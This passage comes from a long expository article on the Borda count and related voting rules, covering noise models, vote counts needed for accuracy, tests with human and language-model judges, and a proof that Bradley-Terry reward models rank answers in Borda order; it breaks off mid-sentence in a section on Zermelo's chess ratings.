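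Some well-known rules have no such noise model. If the same answer is the most likely one given each of two independent sets of votes, it must also be the most likely one given both sets together, because their probabilities multiply. This is essentially the consistency condition in Young's theorem. The Copeland rule, which ranks alternatives by how many rivals each beats by majority, violates it. Conitzer and Sandholm construct two sets of votes for which the rule produces the same ranking, with a first and b second, but it puts b first when the sets are combined. They find similar examples for several other rules based on majority contests.

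### How many votes are enough?

A voting rule can be accurate without being the maximum likelihood estimator for the noise model. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, consider that requirement too strict, since each noise model has only one such estimator. They ask how many votes a rule needs to recover the whole true order with high probability when the votes come from the Mallows model.

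No rule needs fewer votes than Kemeny's to recover the true ranking. The Copeland rule comes close, even though it is never a maximum likelihood estimator. For both rules, the number of votes needed grows only logarithmically with the number of alternatives. This is because the number of votes needed for a reliable majority on any given pair doesn't depend on how many other alternatives there are. Adding alternatives only creates more pairs on which the majority could be wrong.

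Plurality recovers the full ranking very poorly because voters almost never put the worst alternatives first, so first-place votes contain hardly any information about which alternative is worst. If there are twenty alternatives and voters judge 70% of pairs correctly, the lower bound that Caragiannis and colleagues prove implies that plurality needs more than 500,000 votes to get the whole order right three times out of four. Kemeny's rule needs fewer than 100 votes to do the same.

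A number of votes proportional to m² ln(m/ε) is provably enough for the Borda count to recover the true ranking, where m is the number of alternatives and ε is the acceptable chance of an error. This is far fewer votes than plurality needs and looks like many more than Kemeny's rule needs, but it is only an upper limit. The proof allows for a single ballot that puts two alternatives almost m points apart when they are neighbours in the true ranking. Voters rarely misplace anything by that much under the Mallows model, so the Borda count may need far fewer votes than the limit.

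Few people want to rank a hundred answers, which is one reason why most preference data for machine learning consists of comparisons between two. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, analyse the obvious method for such data, which is to count how many comparisons each item wins and sort the items by their totals. They call this the Copeland method, but it is really the Borda count because it adds up individual wins rather than majority victories.

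They assume that every pair is equally likely to come up for comparison and that the outcomes are independent. They assume nothing at all about the probabilities with which one item beats another, which may even form cycles. The goal is to find the top k of m items, and the difficulty depends on the gap Δ between the average win rates of item k and item k + 1. Their theorem comes to this:

- With about 32·m·ln(m)/Δ² comparisons in total, counting wins returns the wrong set with a probability of at most 1/m¹⁴.
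- With fewer than about m·ln(m)/(98·Δ²), any method whatsoever fails at least one time in seven for some set of win probabilities, including some that follow the Bradley-Terry model.

The two expressions grow in the same way, so counting wins is optimal up to a constant factor. But the constant is about 3,000. With 100 answers and a gap of 0.1 between the win rates on either side of the cut-off, the theorem guarantees success after about 1.5 million comparisons and rules it out only below about 470. A somewhat weaker guarantee, with an error probability of at most 1/m², takes a quarter as many comparisons. Anyone planning to collect data would still have to run simulations to find out how many they need within this range.

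Halving the gap Δ quadruples the number of comparisons needed, so most comparisons go towards separating items that are nearly equal. If people judge every pair correctly with the same probability ½ + γ, neighbours in the true order differ in their average win rates by only 2γ/m, and recovering the full order takes a number of comparisons proportional to m³ ln(m)/γ². Tolerating some mistakes requires far fewer comparisons. If up to h of the chosen items may be wrong, the relevant gap is between the item h places above the cut-off and the item h + 1 places below it.

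### What counts as the true order?

Shah and Wainwright need no assumptions about the win probabilities because they define the true order as the order of average win rates, which is what counting wins estimates. Counting wins also recovers the order of real quality only if that order matches the order of average win rates.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, ranking answers by average win rate gives the same order as ranking them by their true scores. An answer with a higher score than another has a better chance against every rival, and so a higher average win rate. The same argument works for any model with that property, whatever its formula for the probabilities.

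In *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data*, Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) study a weaker condition they call low noise, under which any alternative that beats another more often than not also has the higher average win rate. When this holds, the Borda ranking converges to an order that agrees with every majority as the comparisons accumulate. Every Bradley-Terry model meets the condition, but the colours don't, because 60% of people prefer blue to red while red has the higher average win rate. Drawing more comparisons from a population like the five people would make us more certain that red has the highest Borda score, but it wouldn't help us tell whether red is the best colour.

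Robustness to noise can also be studied without assuming a true ranking, by measuring how easily random errors change the winner. In *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting*, Heilman (2022) conjectures that the Borda count best preserves the outcome when some votes are corrupted, among fair methods that never elect a Condorcet loser and give no single voter much influence. The Condorcet loser condition matters because plurality can elect one, and plurality is the most stable method under an older conjecture that lacks this condition. Heilman proves that the older conjecture implies the new one.

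### The cost of computing the ranking

Computing a Borda ranking takes one pass over the ballots to add up the points, then a sort. Kemeny's rule requires finding the best of all possible orders, of which there are 24 with four alternatives, 3.6 million with ten, and more than two quintillion with twenty. Good algorithms don't check them all, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every input as the number of alternatives grows, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

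The difficulty of computing Kemeny's rule is less of an obstacle in practice. The rule is easy to compute for a handful of alternatives, and human judges may not produce the hardest inputs. In *Sorting from Noisy Information*, Braverman and Mossel (2009) give an efficient algorithm that finds the Kemeny ranking with high probability when the ballots come from the Mallows model.

The Borda ranking can also be used to approximate the Kemeny ranking. Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra proved in 2006 that it never has more than five times as many disagreements with the ballots as the Kemeny ranking does. For the colours, the Borda ranking has 5 disagreements and the Kemeny ranking has 4. The guarantee is useful only when people largely agree. If the Kemeny ranking disagrees with more than a fifth of all pairwise votes, as it does for the colours, every possible ranking satisfies the bound.

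### Tests with human judges

Mao, Procaccia and Chen (2013), in *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting*, tested voting rules on questions with known answers. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, ten cents to put four items in order. In one task, workers ranked sliding-tile puzzles by how few moves each was from its solution. In the other, they ranked pictures of scattered dots from fewest dots to most. The researchers made the tasks harder by starting the puzzles further from the solution or by making the numbers of dots more similar. The number of dots started at 200 and rose in steps of 9 in the easiest set of pictures and 3 in the hardest.

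There were four levels of difficulty for each task, with 40 sets of items at each level and about 20 rankings of each set, or some 3,200 rankings per task. The researchers repeatedly drew ten of the rankings for a set and applied five methods to them:

- plurality
- the Borda count
- Kemeny's rule
- maximin, which scores each item by its worst result against any single rival
- a Thurstone model, which estimates a quality for each item on the assumption that errors follow a normal distribution

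They first ran the same methods on simulated votes, again with four items and ten voters. The Borda count was almost always the best of the four voting rules, both at finding the top item and at recovering the whole order. It nearly matched the Thurstone model even when the errors were normally distributed. Kemeny's rule was slightly better only when the simulated voters followed the Mallows model and judged more than 60% of pairs correctly. Plurality was consistently the worst at finding the top item.

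The human rankings confirmed only half of this. For the whole order, Borda, Kemeny and Thurstone were about equally good, and plurality and maximin were clearly worse. Depending on the difficulty, the methods got roughly 0.6 to 1.8 of the six pairs wrong, compared with 3 for guessing. The methods picked the wrong top item in roughly 10% to 50% of cases, compared with 75% for guessing, and Borda was consistently among those with the most mistakes. Its disadvantage was statistically significant at several levels of difficulty, while plurality was never the worst.

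Mao and colleagues conclude that the standard noise models do not predict human errors well. They had expected some trouble with the puzzles because the workers' effort varied widely. Most compared the puzzles in their heads, but some built a physical copy, and a few wrote programs to solve them. The result for the dots surprised them more, since people can do little with those pictures except look at them. One possible explanation is that people choose the first item with some care and arrange the others more carelessly. The lower places would then add more noise than information about which item is best, but the Borda count still gives them full weight.

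The Borda count gives all voters equal weight, which is natural for a compromise, but an estimate can be more accurate if voters who know more or put in more effort count for more. Pitis and Zhang work out how much weight each voter should get, given the number of observations that voter has made. When there are two alternatives and each voter has observed both equally often, the best weight grows with the square root of the number of observations, so a voter with four times as many observations should count double. For more alternatives, they derive an approximate rule by treating each pair as independent, which is never quite true of rankings. Their rules outperformed both the usual ones and simpler ways of giving experienced voters more weight, but a developer can use them only with reliable information about each annotator's experience.

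Shah and Wainwright compared counting wins with Spectral MLE, a more elaborate method that assumes the Bradley-Terry model. In simulations with 500 items, both methods found the top 125 without error when the data followed that model, but Spectral MLE often failed when the data didn't. In one simulation, it failed because of a single item that always beat the top quarter of the others and always lost to the rest. Counting wins made no mistakes in the five simulations where the gap was as large as the theory requires, and it took about 100,000 times less computation.

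Shah and Wainwright also used three sets of real comparisons from Mechanical Turk, in which workers judged distances between cities, the pitch of piano keys, and the number of spelling mistakes in a text. Between 17% and 40% of the answers were wrong. Ranking items by their number of wins consistently identified the top quarter of the items more accurately than Spectral MLE did. The sets were small, with 8 to 16 items and at most 408 comparisons, and Shah and Wainwright did not try Kemeny's rule or plurality on them.

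### A newer test with language models as judges

In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six language models from OpenAI and Anthropic answer the same questions and rank all six answers, including their own. They combined the six rankings for each question with several voting rules and compared the results with the models' ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two models. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement with that ranking, and 0 no relation. These are the averages over one set of general questions:

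| Method | Pearson correlation | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny's rule | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Copeland rule | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Borda count | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Best single model as judge | 0.31 | 0.29 |

Gao and colleagues recommend Kemeny's rule, which was also the most reliable on their other sets of questions. With only six answers to rank, its computing time hardly matters. The Borda count is close behind on one measure and no better than the best single judge on the other. All these differences are small next to the variation from question to question, where the correlations ranged from strongly negative to perfect. The test is also less direct than the ones with puzzles and dots, because Chatbot Arena ranks the models by their overall performance, and the best model overall doesn't always give the best answer to a particular question. When it doesn't, a voting rule that ranks the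 answers correctly gets a lower score.

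## Where do machine learning systems use the Borda count openly, and why?

Developers use the Borda count openly when they have several rankings of the same options and want to combine them into one. Some of these rankings are predictions of how particular people would rank the options, and others come from an AI model that ranks the same answers several times. Developers mostly choose the Borda count because it is simple, uses the whole ranking and lets errors in individual rankings average out. These reasons are partly right, but few developers have compared it with another rule on their own data, and the existing comparisons have mixed results.

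### Letting predictions vote

An organisation that makes hundreds of decisions a day can't ask its members to vote on each one. In a virtual democracy, each person instead compares some example cases, a model learns that person's preferences from the comparisons, and the model's predictions then serve as that person's votes on new cases.

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, tried this with data from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They had about 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million people. Each alternative is a list of 23 features, such as how many people would die and whether they were crossing legally. A person's model gives each feature a weight, and the weighted sum is the alternative's value v to that person:

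P(x beats z) = Φ(v(x) − v(z)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution

This works much like the Bradley-Terry model, with a normal curve in place of the logistic one.

A car has no time to run 1.3 million models before a crash, so the researchers averaged everyone's weights into a single model. They prove that the voting rule then hardly matters. The alternative with the highest value wins, or at least ties, under any rule that treats all voters and all alternatives alike and never penalises an alternative for gaining support. Plurality, the Borda count and the Copeland rule all qualify. This holds because, if red has a higher value than blue, then under the model, every ranking with red above blue is at least as likely as the same ranking with the two swapped. The colour example doesn't fit this pattern. Three people rank blue, red, green and nobody ranks red, blue, green, which favours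 blue, but two people rank red, green, blue and nobody ranks blue, green, red, which favours red.

Averaging the weights is still a choice of rule for combining preferences, one that selects the alternative with the highest average value. This would be the Borda count if everyone's values were evenly spaced, such as 2, 1 and 0. In practice, people who answer more consistently get larger weights and so have more influence on the average.

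Noothigattu and colleagues used the Borda count as a benchmark for their averaged model. In 3,000 test cases, they compared its choice with the winner of a Borda count over rankings drawn from the individual models. The two agreed 98.2% of the time with two alternatives and 95.1% with ten. Averaging therefore rarely changes the winner, but the test doesn't measure whether the individual models were right. Visitors made only about 14 comparisons each, which is very few for estimating 23 weights. In the researchers' simulations with ten features, the learned models picked the right winner 84% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter and 92% after 100.

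### How a food charity used the Borda count

A food charity has more time to decide than a self-driving car and far fewer voters, so its system can count a vote from each voter's model. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) built such a system with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh. Shops and other donors call the charity when they have surplus food, a dispatcher chooses an organisation to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. On busy days, each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whichever organisation was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations.

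The 23 participants were three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should receive a donation, based on factors such as travel time, the local poverty rate and how long ago each had last received food. The researchers fitted a linear model to each person's answers, much as in the Moral Machine study. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules. Asked which version should represent them, ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rules.

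For each new donation, every model ranks all the eligible organisations, and the Borda count combines the rankings. The dispatcher sees the top twelve and makes the final choice.

Votes are weighted by people's roles, as all but one of the participants thought they should be. Lee and colleagues averaged the weights that participants suggested, which gave 46% to the staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. The staff's share is divided among only three people, so each of them counts for about as much as eight donors. This weighting could easily affect the result more than the choice between the Borda count and another rule.

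The researchers tested the system on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with what the dispatchers had actually done.

| | Dispatchers | Borda system |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, 0 = equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |

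Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32. The system spread the food more evenly than the dispatchers did and also shortened the trips. But the simulation included only some of the practical constraints that dispatchers face, and Lee and colleagues didn't run any other voting rule on the same predictions. Much of the gain probably comes from what the participants wanted, such as more food for poorer areas, and another rule might have produced it too.

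The top twelve often included none of the stakeholder groups' first choices. This seems typical of the Borda count, which favours organisations that everybody ranks fairly high, even if no group ranks them first. Seven participants asked to see the groups' first choices as well.

There are also problems that no voting rule can fix. *WeBuildAI*'s participants could weigh only the factors that the researchers selected, and the people who eat the food had no vote. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses the example of assigning students to schools to argue that building algorithms from individual preferences may hinder social justice, and that people need more expressive ways to take part.

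### Do prediction errors matter less under the Borda count?

Lee and colleagues cite a result from *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019), which some of them co-wrote, as one reason for choosing the Borda count. The paper studies which voting rules are likely to give the same result on predicted rankings as on people's true rankings.

Its noise model is the Mallows model, except that each person has their own true ranking instead of everyone sharing one, and the prediction is a noisy copy of that person's ranking. Kahng and colleagues argue that the Mallows model fits this setting better than its usual applications, because the learned models are trained and tested on pairwise comparisons and the Mallows model measures error by the number of pairs in the wrong order.

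The colours show how this kind of noise can overturn a majority. Suppose that 55% of a large group rank blue, red, green and the other 45% rank red, green, blue. The predictions put neighbouring colours in the right order 80% of the time. Blue's supporters rank red directly behind blue, so 20% of the predictions for them put red ahead. Red's supporters rank blue two places behind red, so only about 9% of the predictions for them put blue ahead. The errors therefore take far more votes from blue than from red.

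| | True rankings | Predicted rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Share who prefer blue to red | 55% | 48% |
| Red's Borda points per person | 1.45 | 1.32 |
| Blue's Borda points per person | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| Green's Borda points per person | 0.45 | 0.61 |

Blue wins by majority on the true rankings but loses on the predicted ones, while the Borda count elects red on both. With three alternatives, the noise pulls all the average scores towards 1 by the same proportion, which narrows the gaps but doesn't change the order. With more alternatives, the noise moves some scores more than others, so it can reverse a small gap.

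Kahng and colleagues prove general versions of both results. For any rule that follows the majorities whenever they form a ranking, including Kemeny's and Copeland's, they construct rankings like the ones above in which errors almost certainly change the result. For the Borda count, they prove that two alternatives with a large enough gap between their scores almost certainly keep their order, and that the chance of a reversal shrinks exponentially with the number of voters.

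The required gap depends on the noise. If the predictions order neighbours correctly two times out of three, the proof requires two alternatives to be about 22 places apart on the average ballot. With 23 equally weighted voters, the chance of a reversal is then below one in eight million. This guarantee is useful for a charity with 380 possible recipients, but not for ranking seven chatbot answers, which can't be more than six places apart.

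The researchers also simulated 100 voters and 40 alternatives. The Borda count made no mistakes at the lowest noise levels. At higher levels, mistakes quickly became rarer as the gap between two alternatives grew. They didn't run the same simulations for other rules.

This is a good argument for the Borda count if we already want the result it would give on the true rankings. The test only compares each rule's result on the predicted rankings with its own result on the true ones, so a rule that always chose red, whatever people wanted, would pass perfectly. In the colour example, both rules elect red from the predicted rankings, so someone who thinks blue should win gains nothing by switching to the Borda count.

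Kahng and colleagues say that their two theorems are not directly comparable, because one is about gaps in points and the other about the size of majorities. The counterexample also requires a fairly close vote. In the colour example, blue would have kept its majority if more than 58% of the group had preferred it. In more ordinary conditions, rules based on majorities can do as well as Borda. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (2022) compares five rules on simulated elections with 10 candidates and 100 voters, and finds that Copeland and Borda gave the most robust results when all the voters had noisy copies of one shared order. Those elections lack the two opposed groups that make the majority fragile.

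The assumption about errors may be a bigger problem. Kahng and colleagues put the accuracy of the food charity's models at about 90% and treat their errors as independent. Lee and colleagues tested 14 participants' learned models on new comparisons and found accuracies from 56% to 94%, with an average of 83%. All these models were linear, and some participants rejected theirs because it had learned a rule they disagreed with, such as steadily favouring larger organisations. Adding up the models' votes won't cancel a mistake that many of them share.

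### Choosing which answers to train on

Developers who train language models increasingly get their rankings from other language models, which are cheaper than human annotators but not always consistent. In *Are You Sure?*, Devine (2024) had GPT-4 rank the same seven answers five times, changing only the order in which it saw them and had to comment on them. Only 8.4% of the answers that came first at least once came first all five times.

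Devine used the Borda count to combine the five rankings. The resulting dataset, Mitsu, contains seven models' answers to each of 2,714 prompts in 62 languages. For each prompt, Devine used the answer with the highest Borda score as the good example and the one with the lowest as the bad example. Devine then trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to write answers more like the good examples and less like the bad ones.

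Some training runs used only the prompts on which GPT-4's five rankings agreed most. The evaluation of the models used a chat test in six languages and a multiple-choice reading test in twelve.

| Training data | Prompts | Chat score (out of 10) | Reading test (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | – | 7.42 | 66.4 |
| Everything | 2,714 | 7.71 | 53.5 |
| Most consistent 75% | 2,018 | 7.78 | 66.2 |
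| Most consistent 50% | 1,350 | 7.91 | 60.2 |
| Most consistent 25% | 674 | 7.84 | 66.9 |

A model trained on the half of the data with the most consistent prompts did better in all six chat languages than one trained on a random half. But the differences in chat scores are small, and the reading scores vary too much to suggest a steady effect.

The results are evidence for the filter rather than for the Borda count, since Devine reports no other way of combining the rankings. The filter also makes the choice of voting rule less important because it favors prompts with consistent rankings. If all five rankings are identical, every sensible rule picks the same best and worst answers.

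One smaller test does support scoring each answer separately. GPT-4 had the highest average Borda score of the seven models and GPT-3.5 the lowest, so Devine tried always using GPT-4's answer as the good example and GPT-3.5's as the bad one. This gave a lower average chat score than choosing the examples prompt by prompt.

Repeating a ranking averages out a judge's random errors, but not its consistent biases. In GPT-4's rankings, its own answers had an average win rate of about 0.73, compared with 0.36 for GPT-3.5's. Some of that lead is surely deserved, but Devine cites evidence that GPT-4 rates its own answers more highly than people do. A version of GPT-4 also graded the chat test, so a bias in the training data could also raise the test scores.

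### Expected Borda scores as a reward

A Borda count can also use predicted probabilities instead of actual votes. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *From Perception to Punchline*, do this in HUMOR, a system that writes captions for memes. They assume that people can say which of two captions for the same picture is funnier, but can't reliably compare jokes about different pictures. Their reward model therefore learns only from comparisons within a group of memes that share a picture. It is a Bradley-Terry model that gives each meme a score s. A meme's expected Borda count is the number of rivals in its group that it should beat:

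expected Borda count of y = sum over rivals y′ of σ(s(y) − s(y′))

The system then trains the captioning model to favour captions with higher counts, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

Li and colleagues say that the Borda count turns sparse pairwise data into a coherent ranking and gives a stable training target. The first reason isn't convincing, because the scores already produce a coherent ranking, and under the Bradley-Terry model the expected Borda count always gives the same ranking.

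The count changes the distances between captions, which may help with stability. Suppose three captions have scores of 10, 1 and 0. Their expected Borda counts are about 2.00, 0.73 and 0.27. The best caption's lead over the second is nine times the second's lead over the third in the raw scores, but less than three times in the counts. A caption's count can't exceed the number of rivals in its group, so one extreme score can't dominate the training. However, a caption's reward now depends on which other captions are in the group.

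The researchers tested the reward model on five pictures with 10 to 15 memes each. It agreed well with human rankings when they built it on the vision-language model Keye-VL-8B. The Kendall correlation was then about 0.78 for every picture, up from between 0.05 and 0.29 before training. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the base, the correlation ranged from 0.14 to 0.56.

This last stage of training had a modest effect on the captions. People's ratings of their humour rose from 2.68 to 2.83 out of 5, while ratings of their originality fell from 2.90 to 2.79. Li and colleagues don't report results for training with the raw scores as the reward, so we can't tell how much the Borda count contributed.

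### Voting over a model's own answers

A language model often gives different answers when asked the same question several times. A common way to improve accuracy is to collect several answers and take the most frequent one, which is a plurality vote. Wang, Wang and Huang (2025), in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, instead ask the model to rank possible answers each time. They argue that a single answer doesn't show how the model ranks the alternatives. An option that comes second in every response may be more likely to be correct than one that comes first in half of them and last in the rest.

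They collected eight responses per question and combined them with three rules. One was the Borda count. Another was instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the weakest option until one has a majority of first places. The third was a scoring rule with the same points as Nauru's elections, which fall steeply after first place. These are the average accuracies over six sets of questions for three small models:

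| Method | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen 2.5 (3B) | Gemma 2 (2B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent single answer | 62.5% | 60.1% | 51.7% |
| Borda count | 64.7% | 64.7% | 53.9% |
| Instant-runoff voting | 65.2% | 64.8% | 54.6% |
| Nauru's points | 65.8% | 65.1% | 54.3% |

The Borda count beats the usual method for all three models, by 2.2 to 4.6 percentage points. But it comes last among the rules that use rankings, although the differences between them are small. The other two give more weight to the top places. This fits Mao and colleagues' finding that the Borda count was relatively poor at identifying the best item from human rankings. If people and models both choose their first place more carefully than the rest, giving equal weight to the whole ranking doesn't help when only the winner matters.

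Some of the gain over single answers may come from the prompt rather than the voting. To get rankings, Wang and colleagues show the model worked examples that discuss how plausible each option is, which could itself improve the model's reasoning. A plurality vote over the first choices in the same ranked responses would separate the two effects.

The evidence is similar when the rankings come from several AI judges. In the test by Gao and colleagues, Kemeny's rule beat the Borda count on one measure and roughly matched it on the other.

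### Speed, simplicity and short ballots

Speed is a stronger reason to use the Borda count when a system has many items to rank. Finding the exact Kemeny ranking of 380 organisations could be very slow, while the Borda count only adds up 23 positions for each organisation. But the Copeland rule would also be fast, since a computer can check the roughly 72,000 pairs almost instantly. When there are only seven answers to rank, even the exact Kemeny ranking is quick to find.

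The Borda count has a clearer advantage when people want to know why an option won. The food charity's software shows the average rank each stakeholder group gave an organisation. As Kahng and colleagues point out, people can work out the Borda score from those averages and the groups' weights. They would need more information to work out how many rivals an organisation beats by majority.

The charity's participants liked the Borda count, and several called it democratic or approved of every organisation getting a score. This is only weak evidence that they would prefer it to other rules, because the researchers explained the Borda count and asked if participants could think of alternatives, which three said was difficult.

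The Borda count is also practical when each person can rank only a few items. In a large online course, students can grade one another's work, but nobody can rank a thousand exams. *Aggregating partial rankings with applications to peer grading* (2014) studies a system in which each student ranks a small random bundle, for example eight exams, and each exam's Borda points are added up across its bundles. In simulations with 1,000 students, the Borda count recovered the true order better than two alternatives whenever students made mistakes, though one alternative was slightly better when all the grading was perfect. An exam can still score too low because its bundles happen to contain excellent work, but this effect shrinks as more students grade each exam.

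Other designers of similar systems have avoided voting on individual cases. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a project by Freedman and colleagues for prioritizing patients in kidney exchanges. The researchers had 289 online workers compare eight types of patient, then fitted one weight per type, so that a type's chance of being preferred to another was proportional to its weight. The exchange uses the weights to break ties between plans that would help equally many patients. Noothigattu and colleagues object that such weights don't measure how much good a transplant does. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that helping the young patient is nine times as valuable.

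Most human feedback for language models doesn't allow an open Borda count on each prompt, because there is only one ballot per prompt. Devine quotes OpenAI's explanation that, to save money, most comparisons for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, were labeled by only one contractor each. In such a system, the developer doesn't combine different annotators' preferences until it fits the reward model.

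## Why does a standard reward model rank answers by their Borda scores?

Fitting a reward model to comparisons from people who disagree forces their preferences into one ranking, which under ideal conditions is the Borda ranking. This follows from how the training loss balances wins against losses, so it happens even if the developer doesn't know about the Borda count. In the colour example, red gets the highest score, although three of the five people prefer blue.

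### The theorem

Consider one prompt and a set of possible answers to it. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- There is unlimited data, so that for every pair of answers the developer knows the exact share of people who prefer each one. We can write P(y beats z) for the share who prefer y to z.
- The model can give each answer any score, whatever scores it gives the others.
- Both answers in a pair come independently from the same distribution D, where D(z) is the probability of drawing z.

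The average win rate of an answer y is then its chance of beating a rival drawn from D:

average win rate of y = sum over z of D(z) · P(y beats z)

A draw of y itself counts as a tie, worth one half. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem as follows: if some set of finite scores minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, one answer has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher average win rate. If D makes all answers equally likely, these scores rank the answers in the same order as the ordinary Borda scores.

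The link between reward models and the Borda count doesn't require people's choices to follow the Bradley-Terry model. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* lists a correct Bradley-Terry model as one of the conditions, but the proof works for any table of win shares, even one with cycles. The theorem is most informative when the model is wrong, because if the model were right, ranking by true scores and ranking by win rates would give the same order anyway.

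### The proof

1. Take a single comparison in which the winner's score exceeds the loser's by d. The penalty is log(1 + e^(−d)), and its slope is −(1 − σ(d)). Training therefore pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down with a force of 1 − σ(d), which is the probability that the model gave to the other result. A surprising result pushes hard, and an expected one hardly pushes at all.
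2. Now take all the comparisons between y and one rival z. Write P for the share that y wins and σ for the share that the model predicts. The wins push y's score up by P(1 − σ), and the losses push it down by (1 − P)σ. The difference is P − σ, the observed share minus the predicted share.
3. At the minimum of the loss, the pushes on each score cancel out. For every answer y, this means that

   sum over z of D(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z)) = sum over z of D(z) · P(y beats z)

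The left side is the average win rate the model predicts for y, and the right side is y's actual average win rate.
4. Let f(t) be the average win rate the model predicts for an answer with score t. f rises with t, because a higher score improves the predicted chance of beating every rival. f is the same for all answers, because they all face rivals from the same distribution. By step 3, f(r(y)) equals y's actual average win rate, so an answer with a higher win rate must have a higher score.

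Step 4 uses the assumption about independent draws. If one answer were compared mostly with weak answers and another mostly with strong ones, the two would have different functions f, and equal win rates would no longer imply equal scores.

From the start of training, the votes push the scores towards the Borda order. Suppose all three colours begin with a score of 0, so the model predicts an even split for every pair. Each of the fifteen votes then pushes the winner's score up by one half and the loser's score down by one half. Red has 7 wins and 3 losses, for a net push of 2. Blue has 6 wins and 4 losses, for a net push of 1, and green has 2 wins and 8 losses, for a net push of −3. These are the Borda scores minus their average of 5. As training continues, the distances between the scores change, but the final order is the same.

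The theorem requires finite scores because the loss sometimes has no minimum. If every person preferred both red and blue to green, lowering green's score further would always improve the fit. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) quotes a condition from Ford (1957) that rules this out. However we split the answers into two groups, some answer in each group must have beaten some answer in the other at least once. The colours meet this condition even though nobody prefers green to red, because some people prefer green to blue and some prefer blue to red.

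*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses another solution, a small penalty for large scores, which ensures that the loss always has exactly one minimum. The penalty pulls every score towards zero, so the predicted win rates no longer match the observed ones exactly. But when all pairs are equally likely, the penalty adds the same multiple of the score to each answer's equation. The two sides of the equation therefore still increase together, and the scores still rank the answers in Borda order.

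### What the model learns about the colours

Only differences between scores matter, so we can set green's score to 0. The best-fitting scores are then about 1.55 for red and about 1.24 for blue.

| Contest | Observed | Predicted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% | +18 |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% | +18 |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% | −18 |

The model predicts the wrong win rate for all three pairs, but each answer's average win rate is correct. It predicts that red wins 58% of the time against blue and 82% against green, which averages to red's actual win rate of 70%. Blue's predicted rates of 42% and 78% average to 60%, and green's of 18% and 22% average to 20%.

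The model predicts the wrong winner between red and blue because putting them in the right order would raise the total penalty. If we swapped their scores, giving blue 1.55 and red 1.24, the penalty on the five votes between red and blue would fall from 3.68 to 3.37. But the penalty on the ten votes involving green would rise from 4.72 to 5.33, because everyone prefers red to green and only three people prefer blue to green. More comparisons from the same population wouldn't change this, because the model's scores are already the best fit to the exact percentages.

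The three errors have to be the same size. Each colour is in two contests, and its errors in them must cancel out for its average to be right. With three colours, this is possible only if the errors run in a circle: the model underestimates blue against red, red against green, and green against blue, all by the same amount. So the part of the data that the model can't represent is a cycle. The Bradley-Terry loss cancels this cycle, although nobody decided that it should. Saari wanted such cycles to be cancelled, and Risse opposed it.

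### Only the totals count

If every pair is compared equally often, the fit uses only the number of wins for each answer. Hamilton and colleagues illustrate this with three teams, where A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Reversing all three results still leaves each team with one win, so the fitted strengths don't change.

Two populations with the same Borda scores therefore get identical reward models, with the same scores as well as the same ranking. In a second group, for example, 58% might prefer red to blue, 78% blue to green, and 82% red to green. This group has a clear majority for red and no cycle, unlike the first group. But after rounding, each answer's average win rate is the same in both groups, so the second group would produce the same three scores.

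This property depends on the logistic curve. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, Bühlmann and Huber proved in 1963 that the Bradley-Terry model is the only model based on score differences for which the fitted order always matches the order of total wins. In step 2 of the proof, the push from each contest was the observed share minus the predicted share. The Thurstone model uses a normal curve instead, so the push is that difference times a weight that is larger in lopsided contests. A one-percentage-point error counts about 20% more when the model predicts a result of 89 to 11 than when it predicts an even split.

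This can change the winner. Suppose that 100 people have these rankings:

- 60 rank blue, red, green
- 20 rank red, blue, green
- 18 rank red, green, blue
- 2 rank green, red, blue

Blue has a Borda score of 140 and red has 138, so a Bradley-Terry model puts blue first. A model that uses the normal curve instead puts red first, because it gives extra weight to lopsided results, and red beats green 98 to 2 while blue beats green 80 to 20. But the Borda scores have to be very close for the two models to rank them differently, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the models usually give very similar fits in practice.

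### From chess tournaments to chatbots

The core of the theorem is almost a century old and comes from chess. The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo wanted to rate players in tournaments where some pairs meet more often than others, so that counting wins is unfair. Zermelo (1929), in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, gave each player a positive strength u and assumed that

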